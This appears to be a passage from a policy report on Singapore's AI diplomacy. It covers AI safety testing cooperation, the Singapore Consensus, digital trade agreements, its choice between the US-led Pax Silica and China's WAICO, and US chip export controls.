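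That guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), refers testers to two Singaporean products, a starter kit for testing applications and Moonshot, the free software that Singapore used for both exercises. This shows that Singapore has real but limited influence on testing methods. The guide draws most heavily on a draft from NIST, the American standards institute, and largely leaves agents and adversarial testing to other documents.

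### The Singapore Consensus

China is not a member of the network, but Singapore has brought Chinese and American researchers together at meetings it hosts. In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met there to agree on which problems in AI safety research most need work. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), groups the problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth group, on preparing society for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. Contributors to the new edition include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.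 They could agree partly because companies and countries that compete to build more capable AI still share an interest in managing its risks, at least where the research does not expose trade secrets. Agreement was also easier because a list of research priorities does not oblige anyone to fund the research or share the findings.

### The AI articles in digital economy agreements

Australia and Singapore signed their digital economy agreement in August 2020, and it took effect that December. Its Article 31, on AI, has provisions of three different strengths.

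In the weakest provisions, the parties only recognise that AI is increasingly important, that ethical governance frameworks are needed, and that aligning them across countries would help. In the next group, the parties "shall endeavour" to promote such frameworks in international forums, take recognised principles into account and exchange experience of regulation. In the firmest, they "shall cooperate" by sharing research and industry practice, promoting responsible use, and encouraging links between researchers and business. Even this duty applies only in line with each country's own policies, so each government largely decides how much to do.

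If Australia made safety tests compulsory for hiring software and refused to accept a report from a tester in Singapore, a Singaporean company would have to pay for a second test. Singapore's government could raise the matter with Australia and cite their shared aim of aligning frameworks, but it would have no case under Article 31, which does not require either country to accept the other's tests.

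Other parts of the same agreement give AI companies more protection. Neither government may stop businesses from transferring data across the border for their work, with exceptions for public policy. Neither government may demand a program's source code as a condition of sale, although a regulator can still ask for the code in a specific investigation. A chatbot company that stores its data in Singapore and sells in Sydney would rely on these rules far more than on the AI article.

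Singapore's other agreements vary the pattern:

| Partner | Signed | How it deals with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chile and New Zealand | June 2020 | The parties try to promote ethical frameworks and to consider principles such as explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values |
| UK | February 2022 | The AI article also covers other emerging technologies |
| South Korea | November 2022 | The parties promote ethical frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible use |
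| EU | May 2025 | No article devoted to AI; cooperation on it rests on separate, non-binding texts |

The agreement with Chile and New Zealand is the most interesting for Singapore's influence. Its principles are close to those in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, whose second edition had come out five months earlier. Other countries can also join, as South Korea did in 2024, and new members accept the AI article along with the rest of the agreement. But a member government can consider one of the principles and still decide against it.

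### AI memoranda and what came of them

The more specific promises are in non-binding memoranda and statements. Teo and Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, signed one on AI safety in November 2024. The two governments planned to work on research, international norms and standards, and frameworks for testing AI throughout its life cycle, according to Thian's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. That same month, MDDI and the European Commission agreed an administrative arrangement on AI safety, covering information sharing, joint testing and standards. Singapore's and France's institutes followed with a joint statement in May 2025, which TechNode Global reported. Australia and Singapore had already signed a memorandum on AI alongside their 2020 agreement, mainly to share good practice and support the commercial use of AI.

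A sceptic could say that most of this amounts to promises to talk. On the wording alone that is fair, since a government could honour almost all of it by holding a few meetings a year. The record of work is better than the wording. All four of these partners took part in the joint tests:

- The UK led the cybersecurity work in the third exercise while Singapore led the rest.
- The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).
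- France tried a different model and different instructions for the machine judge.
- Australia ran the Mandarin tests independently in the second exercise, and drew on researchers from its national science agency, as its government explains in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The memoranda are harder to credit with this work, because all four partners belong to the network and might well have done the same without a separate agreement with Singapore. A memorandum can still help by giving officials permission to spend time on a project, but the test reports describe the work as the network's.

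Singapore's work with Japan and South Korea shows more clearly what two governments can do on their own. Singapore and Japan produced the joint testing report that Teo took to Paris. With South Korea, Singapore tested whether AI agents could do 12 realistic office and customer service tasks without leaking data. Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but still mishandled the data, according to Singapore AISI's resource page, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A company that checks only whether its agent completes the task would miss this. Twelve tasks are too few to rank models or support a regulation, but the two institutes published both their findings and the difficulties they had, so other testers can build on the method.

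## Can Singapore keep working with both the United States and China on AI?

In early December 2026, Singapore still had official AI ties with both the United States and China, but those with the United States were closer. It had joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains, a year earlier. It was still considering an invitation to the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026. So far, the export and investment controls that Washington and Beijing impose unilaterally have restricted Singapore more than either grouping has.

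### Official ties with each government

Under President Joe Biden, Singapore's main channel with Washington was the Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue. At its first meeting, in October 2023, the two governments chose six areas for cooperation, including AI, data governance, quantum technology and defence innovation (US-ASEAN Business Council, *United States and Singapore Deepen Strategic Technology Cooperation*). They also planned a joint group on AI governance. The group had been set up by June 2024, when the governments announced a talent programme for young people, women and future leaders in technology (MDDI, *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence*). Secretary of State Antony Blinken co-chaired the second dialogue in Singapore that July (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue*,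 2024).

At the first dialogue, Singapore and the United States also announced that IMDA and the American standards institute NIST had matched AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Companies could use the resulting table, which MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* calls a "crosswalk".

Suppose a Singapore company sells software that screens loan applications and has used AI Verify to test it for bias. A bank in New York asks how the company follows NIST's framework. The company looks up its bias tests in the table, finds the matching parts of the American framework, and sends the bank its existing results and records. It then does new work only on the parts that AI Verify does not cover.

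The two agencies wanted to cut companies' costs, according to Hi-Network's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance*, but the table only shows where two voluntary documents overlap. It does not require the bank or an American regulator to accept a Singaporean test. It also predates Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, and officials have to update it whenever either document changes.

It is less clear how much of the dialogue has survived under President Donald Trump. When MDDI described its bilateral channels to Parliament in September 2026, it named the Cyber Dialogue with the United States but not the technology dialogue. Senior officials have stayed in contact. In November Teo met Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, and Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions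 on Megaspeed case* that Teo and Landau discussed using Singapore's 2027 ASEAN chairmanship to advance shared digital priorities.

Singapore has a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. MDDI named it in the same answer but did not describe its agenda or any results, so it is hard to compare with the American dialogue. Singapore also meets both powers in wider settings, such as the research conferences behind the Singapore Consensus. In 2026 Teo became a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission. The UN's telecommunications agency started the commission, which has American and Chinese members.

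### What Singapore signed with the United States

Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, along with Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It sent a senior civil servant, Chng Kai Fong. MDDI (2025) described the declaration as non-binding.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is loosely worded, even for a declaration. Its signatories encourage partnerships along the whole supply chain, from mineral refining to frontier models, and seek to build trusted networks and data centres. They promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They do not name China, but they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against unfair trade practices where appropriate, and cooperate on enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies. Nothing in the declaration stops a signatory from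 buying Chinese models or joining a Chinese-led organisation.

Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to sign Pax Silica at the start. Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, attributed this to its governance, capital markets, logistics and data centres (Ang, 2025, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*). Singapore also makes about a tenth of the world's chips. Durante's colleague Atreyi Kankanhalli thought that Singapore would be included in US discussions of joint ventures and gain some protection against supply shocks.

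Faye Simanjuntak, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, sees the signature as a way to hedge while giving up little, for a country that trades heavily with China but relies on the United States for security. The decision did not follow public opinion. In a 2026 survey by Singapore's ISEAS institute, 66.3% of Singaporean respondents said they would side with China if forced to choose between the two powers, up from 47.1% a year earlier.

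The promise of access soon proved weak. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US nationals. Singapore got no exemption, although it had signed the declaration six months earlier. Washington later lifted the order, which Simanjuntak notes had come without warning.

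Pax Silica still kept growing. India joined in February and the Philippines in April, and it had 25 signatories by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. By then 35 countries had also signed a separate American text from June, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its signatories take on no firm duties, but they support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and intend to expand access to computing power and to both open and closed models.

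It is unclear whether Singapore is one of the 35. The version that Japan's foreign ministry published has no list of signatories, and a Reuters report in the Taipei Times says only that they include members of Pax Silica. Singapore could have accepted most of the text without changing its policies, since it already favours light regulation and foreign investment in data centres.

### WAICO and the American draft letter

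On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO. The founders include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Five of ASEAN's eleven members are also founders: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar.

Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Governments normally set up such bodies by treaty, so joining would probably be a more formal step for Singapore than signing Pax Silica was. WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are too general to give much idea of what a member would have to do.

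At first the United States did not ask its partners to keep away from China. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, rejected a "purity test" for members. But on 14 August Reuters reported on a much tougher State Department draft letter, which warned the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement that countries that also joined China's framework would be excluded from Pax Silica. The draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both groupings.

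The draft ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" but did not name China or WAICO. Singapore could argue that Pax Silica and WAICO do not duplicate each other because one deals with supply chains and the other with governance. An unnamed US official was blunter than the draft, telling Reuters that countries could not have it both ways.

On 9 September, MDDI told Parliament that Singapore had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it alongside its other engagements with China and on AI. It added that ASEAN had no position on either grouping. By early December, Singapore had not announced a decision, and Washington had not publicly confirmed sending the letter.

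### Should Singapore join WAICO?

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at NUS, argues that joining WAICO would give Singapore more say over AI governance standards if the organization does substantive work and operates independently, according to *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (Sun Media, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of press reports. *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* (Hao, 2026) argues that WAICO could make AI cheaper for Asian companies to adopt if it supports compatible standards and wider access to technology. Both arguments fit Singapore's interest in interoperability.

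Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy argues that membership would also give Singapore technology it cannot develop at home and make it less dependent on the United States. His argument is less persuasive while anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. It would become stronger if China closed off some of them. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access.

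The main argument against joining is that Washington might retaliate. Analysts cited by Sun Media warned of American technology sanctions and more limited dealings with US-aligned partners. Exclusion from Pax Silica alone would do Singapore little harm, because the declaration guarantees so few benefits. Losing access to chips or frontier models would be far worse. Chen (2026), an analyst at Singapore's RSIS, gives a reason to take that risk seriously. *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* describes a United States increasingly willing to act alone on high-end chips, even at its partners' expense.

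There is also a good case for delaying a choice between the two powers, because a government that has not decided has given neither a reason to punish it. Wong, Babic and Ilovski, academics in Hong Kong and Seoul, think ASEAN's members can still draw on both American and Chinese technology. They advise member states to resist the American call for allegiance and build their own capabilities. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University warns that a binary choice could force governments into decisions that displease one power or the other, according to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026).

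Chong's condition is also a reason to wait, since nobody can tell whether WAICO is independent until it has hired staff, written rules and perhaps disagreed with Beijing. But if Singapore waits, the founders will make many of these decisions without it. That could matter even if WAICO cannot enforce anything. Milev (2026) argues in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* that WAICO does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI, and Singapore's own guides for ASEAN spread without such authority.

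Waiting to join WAICO looks like the better choice for now. Singapore can probably still join later, but if it joined now and the United States retaliated, leaving might not restore its access to American technology.

### The sale of Manus

American and Chinese companies both use Singapore as a base. OpenAI opened an office there in 2024 and committed S$300 million in May 2026, and Tencent and Alibaba have expanded there, according to *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026). American firms mostly want customers in the region, while Chinese firms often use Singapore as a first step towards selling to the rest of the world.

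Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, partly to avoid scrutiny from Western regulators and partly to raise money from abroad. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus was legally a Singapore company, but Beijing claimed jurisdiction because the company still had operations in China.

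Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who works on China, expects the same scrutiny for any AI start-up founded in China that seeks an American buyer, wherever it is registered. Singapore cannot free the companies it admits from a government that still has power over their founders, staff or technology. A Chinese start-up that only wants customers in Jakarta or Tokyo has less to fear from the Manus case, so Singapore keeps much of its appeal as a base.

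### American chip controls

American chip controls affect Singapore more directly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would also need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. It said these countries posed a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, meaning chips sold there might end up serving China. The rule takes effect 90 days after its official publication, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

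The licence requirement does not apply to American companies that run data centres in the five countries (AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026)). Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without the new licence, while a Singaporean competitor would have to wait for its supplier to get one. This could make Singapore even more dependent on American cloud companies.

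The rule also covers remote use. Until November, a data centre in Singapore could legally rent Alibaba or ByteDance computing power on chips that nobody could legally ship to China. Data centres will now have to check who ultimately owns their customers, so that a Chinese company cannot rent the chips through a subsidiary. Online retailers and social media companies have a narrow exemption. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* (Okun and Viterale, 2026) concludes that companies in Singapore and Malaysia will find it harder to belong to both the American and the Chinese technology systems.

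Signing Pax Silica did not protect Singapore from any of this. The five countries include Singapore, a founding signatory, along with Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which are founders of WAICO. The Philippines, which joined Pax Silica later, is not on the list. Washington evidently chose the countries for the risk of diversion, not for their membership in either group. Singapore may therefore do more for its access to chips by showing where they go than by declining to join WAICO.

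Prime Minister Wong has tried to limit the damage without agreeing to enforce American law. He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use it to evade them, and that American officials can carry out checks there, according to Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. American officials had already done so in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that the United States suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Wong expected the effect on trade passing through Singapore to be manageable. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there. He was more worried about the supply of chips for companies and data centres in Singapore.

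A criminal case shows how Singapore draws this line. After an anonymous tip-off, police investigated servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and probably contained chips under American controls. Prosecutors allege that executives of the Aperia group of companies lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 about who would use the servers, which would be fraud under Singapore law. They have not charged anyone with breaking the American controls. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that police had frozen a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

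The case is still before the courts. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July, according to ChinaTechNews's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026). On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person over 917 servers that two other companies had acquired from Aperia, bringing the total to five people and six companies (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026)).

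Prosecuting the alleged lies lets Singapore protect its reputation with American suppliers while applying only its own law. But on 12 November Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that American authorities had given it little help with its investigation of Megaspeed. Four days later the Commerce Department announced the new licences.

Helberg was friendlier on 1 December, when he praised Singapore's cooperation and said that Washington wanted the country to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). Singapore has long wanted such a role. But Helberg also said that the United States needs to know who can use a chip from abroad, as well as where it is installed. A standard that satisfied Washington would therefore have to help data centres identify Chinese customers and, in many cases, turn them away.
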